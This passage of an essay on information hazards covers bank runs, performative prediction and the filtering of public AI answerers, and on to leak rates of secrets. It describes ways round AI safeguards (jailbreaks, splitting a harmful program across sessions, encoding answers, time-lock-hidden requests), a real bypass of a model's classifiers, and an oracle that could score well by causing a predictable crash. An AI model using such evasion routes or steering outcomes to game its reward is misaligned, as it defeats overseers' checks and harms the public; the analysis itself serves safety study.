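| Competitiveness | A rival gaining an advantage | Protects insiders, harms outsiders | Weak | Ordinary business facts can confer an advantage |

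Hazards to computer systems do not fit the table well, because some answers, such as the code for a computer worm, do damage when a machine runs them, whatever the person who received them intended. A filter can look for malicious code, and restricting who receives answers helps only if the trusted readers do not run the code by mistake.

### One true answer about a bank

Suppose an oracle truthfully answers that Harbour Street Bank is insolvent. The bank owes its uninsured depositors $10 billion, but its assets are worth only $9.5 billion. If it closed today and shared out its assets, every depositor would get 95 cents on the dollar. If half of them first withdrew their $5 billion in full, the rest would share $4.5 billion and get 90 cents. If the bank also lost $1 billion by selling assets in a hurry to pay the first half, the rest would get 70 cents.

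If only the regulator reads the answer, it can make the bank raise money or arrange an orderly sale before anyone panics. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, already does something similar. It keeps a list of troubled banks and does not publish their names. BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC says problem bank list grew by 8 lenders last quarter* explains that a bank goes on the list if it scores 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 is worst, and then gets its own plan for fixing its problems. The FDIC does publish the number of banks on the list, which fell from 47 to 39 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses*.

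The regulator still has to act on what it learns. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised it, concluded that when its supervisors found weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Hill (2025), in *Proposal Regarding Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, adds that most of the supervisors' outstanding criticisms had nothing to do with the bank's core financial risks. One concerned interest rates, but it was about the bank's modelling, not the shortfall in its balance sheet. An oracle might have told the supervisors what they had missed. But if they had kept the answer secret without acting on it, the secrecy would only have given more people time to deposit money in a failing bank.

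If only one trader reads the answer about Harbour Street Bank, there may be no run, at least at first. But a trader who owns $1 million of the bank's shares can sell them to someone who does not know that they may soon be worthless. This information asymmetry exists because so few people have read the answer, and the buyer would have been safer if the answer had been public.

If every depositor reads that a bank is in trouble, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, even if none of them is hostile or mistaken. Something like this may have happened to Silicon Valley Bank. Mollman (2023) recounts in *The first social media bank run* that on 23 February the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart pointed out that the bank had been "technically insolvent" in the previous quarter if its assets were valued at market prices. About two weeks later, investors and depositors tried to withdraw $42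 billion in a single day. Another newsletter writer, Evan Armstrong, argued that Hobart's readers included nearly every venture capitalist Armstrong knew, and that they began to watch the bank closely. After it reported poor earnings, he argued, some of them told their companies to move their money. The head of one investment firm called the run an unintended consequence of investors "trying to do the right thing for their own companies".

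Armstrong's account is a theory, and the poor earnings might have caused a run even without the newsletter. Richter (2025), in *FDIC Ends Disclosing Total Assets of Banks on "Problem Bank List"*, blames the losses the bank disclosed in its own financial statements, along with its dependence on large uninsured deposits. If Armstrong is right, Hobart created an attention hazard by pointing to assets that anyone could have looked up.

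Silicon Valley Bank's customers also knew each other. In Liberty Street Economics' *Banks Runs and Information* (2023), the economists Haelim Anderson and Adam Copeland compare them with the depositors of small rural banks in the early 1930s, who lived near one another and could easily spread the word. They found that households kept more of their money in a bank during a crisis when its balance sheet was harder to see. They also describe how deposit insurance makes bad news less dangerous without hiding it, since insured depositors have little reason to run, whatever they read. About 97% of American accounts are fully insured, but these hold only 48% of the money, and Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were mostly uninsured. The same sentence about a bank is therefore much more dangerous when its readers are uninsured and know each other than when it reaches an equal number of insured strangers.

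A filter could block any statement that a named bank is insolvent. This would stop the most obvious answers, but also many warnings that depositors and investors should hear. Blocking everything from which people could work out the same thing would be harder. Until 2025 the FDIC published the combined assets of the banks on its list of problem banks, without naming them. A sudden jump in the total meant that a large bank had joined. According to American Banker's *Banking finishes 2024 strong but less so for small banks*, the FDIC's acting chairman, Travis Hill, ended the practice because the figure could lead to runs, lead people to suspect the wrong bank, or make supervisors hesitate to downgrade a troubled one. S&P Global reported a similar problem with a bank's regulatory filing, which pointed to a possibly failing bank despite its redactions.

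Richter objects that the FDIC had published the total since 1990, and that fear of disclosure discourages bankers from taking foolish risks. Anderson and Copeland accept that disclosure disciplines banks, but think that regulators also need to manage information during a crisis. Wide disclosure can give bankers a reason to stay solvent and also make things worse once a bank is insolvent.

The regulators' rules for sharing confidential information depend mostly on who the reader is and why they need it. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a proposed rule, would let a bank share confidential supervisory information with its lawyers, its majority shareholder, certain service providers and some potential merger partners without asking permission. Each recipient would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the bank would need a business purpose for sharing the information.

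### Predictions that change what they predict

Harbour Street Bank is insolvent whether or not anyone hears about it. But a prediction that a healthy bank will collapse by Friday can come true because people hear it and withdraw their money. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. The change can also make the prediction fail. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then switch to and fill.

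The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative published forecast would alter the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied by distinguishing private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. They and Herbert Simon showed that a public prediction can still come true under a fairly mild condition.

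Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a function *R*. If the published prediction is *ŷ*, a number between 0 and 1, the outcome is *R*(*ŷ*), also between 0 and 1. A prediction comes true if *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*). The graph of *R* fits inside a square, with predictions along the bottom and outcomes up the side. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If *R* is continuous, meaning its graph can be drawn without lifting the pencil, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the prediction equals the outcome.

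The curve may touch the diagonal more than once. Suppose that customers of a healthy bank normally withdraw 5% of their deposits in a week. A published prediction of 5% alarms nobody and comes true, but a published prediction of 90% would also come true, because it would send everyone to the bank. Someone checking the oracle's record for accuracy could not tell the harmless forecast from the ruinous one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a related result about statistical forecasts, that one can always efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity. It also shows that these predictions can lead to poor results, including forecasts that match the average outcome but explain none of the variation around it.

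Other models assume that a forecast moves the probability of an event towards the forecast value. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), an event has probability *p* if there is no forecast, and a forecast *p̂* changes it to *αp̂* + (1 − *α*)*p*, where *α* measures the forecast's influence. If a bank has a 10% chance of failing and someone publishes a forecast of 60%, an *α* of one half raises the real chance to 35%. If only one discreet regulator reads the forecast, *α* might be close to zero and the chance would stay near 10%. An accurate forecast of 10% does no harm in this model, however many people read it, because it leaves the probability unchanged. The model therefore fits exaggerated warnings better than it fits a run that an accurate forecast could start.

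The same paper has a second model for forecasts that defeat themselves. If voters hear that their candidate is almost certain to win, some stay at home. In the model, a public forecast *p̂* pulls the probability towards one half with a weight of 4(*p̂* − 0.5)², so forecasts near 0 or 1 have the most effect. For a candidate who really has a 95% chance, an honest public forecast of 95% has a weight of 0.81 and reduces the chance to about 59%. Such an answer can be true, as Bostrom requires, when a few people read it but false when everyone does.

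In real cases, it is hard to measure how much a public forecast changes the event it predicts. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) studies prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a public forecast. When the price rises, traders, journalists, donors and politicians take it as a sign that informed opinion has shifted and adjust what they do, which can make the event more likely. The paper treats a jump from 19% to 50% in about a day as publicly reclassifying an event from unlikely to plausible. But whatever raised the price may also have influenced donors directly, and the paper acknowledges that researchers do not yet have methods for separating the two effects.

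A large readership can also give an oracle a bad incentive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well: learning what the world is like, and steering it towards something easier to predict. If millions of people act on an oracle's forecasts and its designers reward it for accuracy, it may score higher by causing a predictable crash than by trying to forecast an unpredictable market. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) raises this possibility for an AI that predicts share prices and might influence whether people buy or sell. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) adds that the highest-scoring forecast is typically one that such an oracle would no longer believe after considering the forecast's effects, which makes the forecast much less useful for decisions. It proposes making predictors compete, which would not reduce the readership.

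A self-defeating forecast stays accurate if few people read it, but people often forecast problems such as disease and poverty in order to reduce them. If an oracle forecasts a famine and only six people read the answer, they may do too little to stop it, and the forecast will be correct. If the whole country reads it, farmers, charities and ministers may act in time to prevent the famine.

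## What can a filter on a public answerer catch, and what must it miss?

Anyone can question a public answerer, so its developer cannot restrict who hears the answers and has to control what they contain. The usual defences are training the model to refuse, training it to answer only in part, and running classifiers alongside it. Developers generally combine them, because each makes mistakes.

### Refusals

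In refusal training, a developer rewards a model for helping with safe requests and declining unsafe ones. The model learns to detect signs of bad intent, so its behaviour can depend heavily on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both asked for the same technical figures, but one read like an engineering problem and the other more like a demand for instructions. The model answered the first in full and refused the second.

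People who mean harm also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biological requests, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These figures exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI used attacker programs to write prompts to defeat its older models. But half the prompts came from an attacker program that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the test.

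### Partial answers

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also rewarded its models for what they write, using a method it calls safe completion. The method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and for safety, *s*, and the reward is *h* × *s*. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5 the pyrotechnics question, it withheld the figures and recommended safety standards, a licensed technician and the manufacturer's data sheet.

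OpenAI changed its rules to match. The test used to be whether a person was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Someone who asks how car thieves work can therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. The researchers also compared two models that differed only in that training, one using safe completion and the other refusal training. Safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts. Human reviewers who had not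 seen OpenAI's rules rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were usually less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Later research has also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps a model refusing the same questions but steers its refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives.

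Leaving out detail works well against data hazards but does much less against idea hazards, which need little detail.

### Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

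That version checked questions and answers separately, so an answer that looked innocent by itself could pass even if the question made its real meaning clear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save money, it starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces internally as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

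Anthropic paid testers to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts a bypass as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
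|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last rate is not very precise because it is based on one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours of work. None of those attempts produced a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such methods for the design in the third row, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

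A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one conversation in 2,000, doesn't show how many of the refusals fall on biologists, because it is an average over all conversations and most have nothing to do with weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. It had also widened what it calls the safety margin in cybersecurity, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to be sure of catching harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the biology diversions by about 85%. The system still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1, which wrongly blocked fewer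 requests than Fable 5 had at launch.

OpenAI's monitor for Astra also has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and a second model decides where each answer falls in a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra's safeguards with the biological questions in BioTIER. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. A filter's catch rate depends a good deal on who chooses the questions. In OpenAI's own biology tests, which covered the model without the monitor, Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely and wrongly refused 2.2% of benign ones.

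### The same question from different people

Suppose a million people send a public answerer an identically worded question about how to test whether a certain software flaw is exploitable. Of these, 999,900 want to protect their own systems and 100 want to break into someone else's. A filter that has only the text cannot tell them apart, so it must either help the 100 attackers or refuse the 999,900 honest people as well. Refusing at random is no better, since stopping half the attackers means stopping half of everyone else, and the attackers can ask again. The filter could allow a partial answer, but a defender testing the flaw may need the same details an attacker needs.

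Now suppose the developer can check who is asking, and the check catches 99% of attackers and wrongly stops 1% of honest people. Among a million people, 100 of them attackers, it refuses 99 attackers and 9,999 honest people, and one attacker gets through. About 99% of the people it refuses are honest, because honest people so greatly outnumber attackers.

The check is still a great improvement. Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to each honest person and each attacker who gets it does *H* units of harm. Without the check, answering everyone is better than refusing everyone only if *H* is below 9,999. With the check, the answer reaches 989,901 honest people and one attacker, so giving it is worthwhile if *H* is below 989,901, a limit 99 times as high. It may be best to answer everyone if the likely harm is a defaced website, but if it is an epidemic, one attacker may be too many even with the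 check.

Attackers and defenders seldom ask identical questions, and a filter can catch people who say outright that they want to hurt someone. But a careful attacker will write what a defender would write. Anthropic has a category for security work that can be either legitimate or harmful, such as breaking into a client's network to test its defences. It says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". For Fable 5, it chose to block all such work until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be trustworthy.

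Developers have therefore started to consider who is asking as well as the text. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk and looser limits to vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests of writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with the access meant for defenders. A system that gives two people different answers to the same question has begun to restrict its audience as well as filter text.

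### Knowledge that no list contains

A classifier learns from examples of content that people already recognise as dangerous. Anthropic generates these examples from its written rules, and OpenAI's monitor relies on a list of threats. An oracle's own discoveries might be dangerous in ways that nobody has yet recognised, as the physics of 1925 was.

Blocking a whole field gives some protection against dangers nobody has thought of, but only within that field. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology, it also blocked unforeseen biological dangers. If Astra made a dangerous discovery in metallurgy, the first stage of OpenAI's misuse monitor would probably let it through as off-topic, and the main remaining safeguard would be the model's own training.

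The harm an answer can do also depends on what people already know. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and it is less strict about the rest. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed Log4Shell when no other tool could find it would have given attackers something new. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same answer adds nothing. A filter therefore needs current information about what other tools can find, and it has to recognise a new flaw as new. This is hard for a classifier, which is usually a smaller model than the one that found the flaw.

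Cunningham and colleagues had testers try to get answers to eight questions that Anthropic already knew were dangerous, so their results do not settle how well classifiers handle new dangers.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that two short messages, each safe alone, might be dangerous together. Public answerers have the same problem on a larger scale. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a malicious program can consist of ordinary functions, which someone could ask for in separate conversations. A filter could classify every answer correctly and still let the whole program through. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes the possibility that a user combines permitted steps from different sessions, accounts and products.

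The asker still has to know which parts to request and how they fit together, and someone who knows that needs less help. In the extreme case, the parts are letters of the alphabet, and anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the message.

A long project can also give a filter more chances to block it. OpenAI thinks that someone trying to make a known biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps. If a filter had an even chance of blocking each of ten steps, and the person could not retry a blocked step, all ten would get through about one time in a thousand. This calculation does not apply to steps that look entirely innocent, because a filter has no reason to block them. To catch those, the developer has to connect one person's questions over time. OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity adds up to a worrying pattern, but it would have more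 trouble connecting the questions of several people working together.

### What a refusal gives away

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether there is a cheap way to make a certain poison, and the oracle's filter blocks only dangerous answers. "No" is harmless, so the filter lets it through. A refusal therefore means "yes", and the asker learns that the search is worth pursuing, which may be enough to create an idea hazard. To avoid this, the filter must refuse the question whatever the true answer is, much as the adviser in Mattsson and colleagues' game sent the same uninformative message in two different situations.

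A filter that refuses fewer harmless questions frustrates fewer honest people, but each refusal reveals more about which questions are dangerous. Suppose 1 question in 100 in some field leads to something dangerous, and a filter refuses all of those. If it also refuses 1% of the harmless questions, about half of its refusals point to a real danger. If it refuses 90% of them, only about one refusal in 90 does. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology diversions by 85%, it presumably made each remaining one more informative.

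A developer could hide that a request was filtered by quietly giving a worse answer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic instead promises to tell users when it blocks a request and sends it to another model. Without that notice, honest users could not tell when they were getting worse help. Safe completions may reveal more than bare refusals, because they often explain what the model is leaving out.

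This may not matter much for now. Someone who is refused help with growing viruses learns that developers worry about viruses, which developers have often said publicly. A refusal would be far more useful to an attacker if it concerned something only the oracle had discovered.

### What the impossibility results prove

Two theoretical papers argue that some of these failures would remain however well developers built their filters. Glukhov and colleagues begin with answers that contain computer programs. They use Rice's theorem, according to which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs are harmless and others are not, so no filter can judge the harmlessness of every program correctly. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.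 A filter can also refuse any program it cannot verify, though it will then refuse some harmless ones.

Their other main result covers any kind of text up to a fixed length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user specifies, and that the user may be able to reverse a rule the filter does not know. It also requires the filter to treat a rewritten answer like the original, because a reader who can reverse the rule learns the same thing from both. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible rule turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter must therefore forbid the permitted text too, since it might be the forbidden one rewritten. This applies to every permitted text, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing.

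This standard is very strict, since a filter fails if a text could be a disguise, however unlikely that is. The proof shows that a suitable rule exists, but a real attacker would need a rule that worked without knowing the forbidden answer in advance, and a model that could apply it reliably. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result does not cover filters that take the question into account, and they did not consider filters that use the model's internal activity. Anthropic's 2026 system uses both the question and the internal activity. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with controls on which users and sources to trust.

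*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that have less computing power than the model. Its proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n* and chooses a number *r*. The solver must square *r* and keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, then repeat both steps on each result until they have been done *t* times. If *n* is 77, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16.

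The maker has a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2¹⁰ by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴, or 16. Cryptographers assume that if the primes are enormous and *t* is very large, nobody can skip the intermediate steps without knowing the primes, even with many computers working at once.

In their main theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent questions, one can construct a model and a second source of questions that make it produce harmful answers. No filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful questions from the innocent ones, because the harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve. They also prove that for any model, one can construct a second model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's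 answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Here an answer counts as harmful if a hypothetical perfect judge of consequences would say so, and the filter cannot consult that judge.

These theorems show that such models can exist, not that ChatGPT or Claude is one, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that apparently artificial weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, for instance, an attacker used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. They also note that filtering answers is trivial where harmful ones are easy to recognise. Their results concern filters that have no access to the model's internal workings, so they do not rule out a probe like Anthropic's.

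A filter that falls short of these standards can still stop nearly everyone who tries to get past it, but its developer cannot get a general guarantee from inspecting text alone. More computing power would not help with the million identical questions, because nothing in the text distinguishes one asker from another.

### Where filtering does better

A filter lets an AI serve everyone. At the refusal rate that Anthropic measured, 1,999 of every 2,000 conversations go ahead, whoever is asking. Nobody has to decide who deserves the answers, and no small group gains the power over everyone else that worried Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. No human reads a blocked answer, so there is no one to bribe, persuade or kidnap for it, and no one who might let it slip.

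Developers can also repair a filter after it fails, whereas nobody can make an untrustworthy reader forget a secret. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify some software flaws. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the bypass had probably done little damage. It expects people to find more bypasses, since making a model completely resistant is "probably impossible".

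Filtering still requires some secrecy. Someone has to write down what is dangerous before a classifier can learn to block it, and a sufficiently detailed list would help an attacker. OpenAI does not publish the scenarios it used to test Astra's biological safeguards, because they may be information hazards. It has shown them only to selected outside experts it trusts.

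## How long does knowledge shared only with trusted readers stay secret?

OpenAI's biological test scenarios will stay secret until an outside expert who has seen them passes them on, or until somebody else works them out. Each expert OpenAI adds increases the risk of a leak, and somebody could still work the scenarios out even if OpenAI had shown them to nobody.

### A simple model

Suppose that *N* people have read a secret answer, and that each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, on purpose, by accident or through theft. Suppose also that outsiders make the same discovery an average of *r* times a year. The chance that the answer is still secret after *t* years is about *e*^(−(*pN* + *r*)*t*), where *e* is about 2.718.

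If *p* is 0.001, each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the answer each year, and ten readers together have about a 1% chance each year. If outsiders never find the answer on their own, about 90% of secrets shared with ten readers survive ten years. With a thousand readers, hardly any survive that long.

| Readers | Rediscoveries per year | Still secret after 1 year | Still secret after 10 years |
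|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 36% | 0.004% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* or *r* for an oracle's answers. But the formula shows when the number of readers matters. If outsiders rediscover the answer once a year on average, removing all ten readers raises the chance that it stays secret for a year only from 36.4% to 36.8%. Leaks would become as likely as rediscovery only with a thousand readers. For an AI's discoveries *r* could be high, since the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

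The formula assumes that readers leak independently, that the risks never change, and that a single leak or rediscovery ends the secret. All of these assumptions can fail. If ten readers keep the answer on the same computer network, one break-in can expose it, and cutting the readership to five does not make the network safer. Readers also differ in how likely they are to leak. If one reader has a 50% chance of leaking within a year and nine others have a 0.1% chance each, the secret has about a 50% chance of lasting the year, and the nine barely change that figure.

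Rediscovery usually becomes more likely as a field advances. Bostrom suggests that in military research, secrets may also leak faster as the leader pulls further ahead, which would limit a country's secret lead over its enemy to about one generation of weapons. The leader can stay ahead by making new discoveries faster than the old ones leak. An oracle's owner could keep an advantage the same way, but each old answer would still eventually reach people who might misuse it.

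The same arithmetic applies to a filter on an AI that answers the public, except that the risk grows with the number of attempts instead of years. If a filter misses one attempt in 10,000 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Keeping the risk to the 1% a year estimated for ten readers would limit attempts to about 100 a year. At the rate Anthropic measured for its best design, 5.1 serious bypasses per million attempts, an attacker would need about 136,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one serious bypass.

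Attempts to get past a filter are not really independent either, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works, while the developer repairs the filter when it notices a bypass. Someone who can find the answer without the AI has no need to get past a filter or bribe a reader, so neither control prevents rediscovery.

### How often do people leak?

Leak rates are hard to estimate because the best-kept secrets leave no record. The best-known attempt, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), examines whether people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. For each of three exposed scandals, Grimes counted the people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that exposure had become at least 50% likely by then.

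Grimes estimated a leak rate for PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. Counting all 30,000 NSA staff, he got about 4 leaks per million people per year. The rate was almost the same for the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. For misleading forensic work at the FBI, where he counted 500 people over six years, the rate was 245 per million, about 60 times as high as for PRISM.

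Grimes calculated that, at the lowest of these rates, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, and 125 people could keep one for a century. At the FBI rate, his formula limits the group to 21 people for ten years. The *p* of 0.001 used above is about four times the FBI rate and reduces that limit to five.

His formula for the group's yearly leak rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, instead of the *pN* used above. The two are nearly equal when *pN* is small, but his can never exceed 1, however many people know the secret. For a thousand readers with a *p* of 0.001, it gives 0.63 leaks a year instead of 1, but the secret still has well under a 1% chance of lasting ten years.

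The original paper also contained an error. When the number of conspirators changed over time, the equation multiplied the current yearly risk by the total time, as if the risk had always been the same. In one example with 5,000 conspirators, the probability of exposure rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell as they died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol complained that statisticians had known how to handle changing risks since 1972. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes added up the risk over the whole period instead, so that the probability never falls. His figures for a group of constant size did not change. He later restated the corrected model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that a group that has kept its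 secret for 20 years faces the same risk as a new one.

The more serious objections concern the data. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out that all three secrets came out, and nobody knows how many similar ones did not. Including those would lower the estimated leak rate. He also objects to counting an organisation's whole staff, since most employees never learn its secrets. Counting them makes the estimate too low. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a leak rate 100 times as high, about 0.0004 a year. Hagen also cites the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who argues that the whistleblowers were not conspirators. Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance and decided to reveal it.

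Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, and Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, two NSA employees, had disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance before Snowden, but little came of it until he supplied proof. This objection matters less for a dangerous answer, because a weapon-maker who obtains a design can test it whether or not the public believes the leak.

Grimes's scandals are an imperfect guide to such answers for other reasons. His rates could be too low, because he counts only leaks that became public and a spy tries to pass on secrets unnoticed. They could also be too high, because his whistleblowers were exposing wrongdoing, and a scientist who has read a dangerous answer may have none to expose. There is no good reason to prefer any particular value of *p* between his lowest estimate and the much higher value in the table. It is more certain that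 risk increases with the number of people who know.

### When a trusted reader decides to publish

A loyal reader may come to believe that publishing would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing could help people prepare defences but could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group want to keep quiet, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

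Suppose that publishing has a true value of −1, meaning that it does more harm than good, but nobody knows this. Each person estimates the value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A person publishes if their estimate is above zero, which requires an optimistic error of more than 1. One person has about a 16% chance of making such an error. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The estimates are correct on average, but the most optimistic person decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

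Unlike the risk of an accidental leak, the risk of deliberate disclosure is greatest when people first decide whether to keep a secret, or when something makes them reconsider. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that fission might produce an enormous explosion and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Someone's discretion in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do in an emergency.

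The unilateralist's curse depends on people making different mistakes. If ten readers rely on the same misleading briefing, they may all make the same mistake, so the number of readers matters less. Discussion could help them share evidence, but sharing it may reveal the very knowledge they are deciding whether to disclose.

Another remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In an example where publishing is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. The group could also let one member decide. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards publication. The others could still disagree with the decision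 as long as they obeyed it.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors admit this. People who defied a consensus have sometimes done a great deal of good, as Grimes's whistleblowers did. The mathematics shows that a large group will publish too often when publication is harmful, but not how often publication is harmful.

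Outsiders who were never trusted with a secret can also decide to disclose it. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. According to Bostrom and colleagues, only four governments were thought to have the secret, and each had decided not to disclose it. The staff thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. In the survival model this counts as rediscovery, and vetting official readers more carefully would not have prevented it.

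### Fission: keeping results out of the journals

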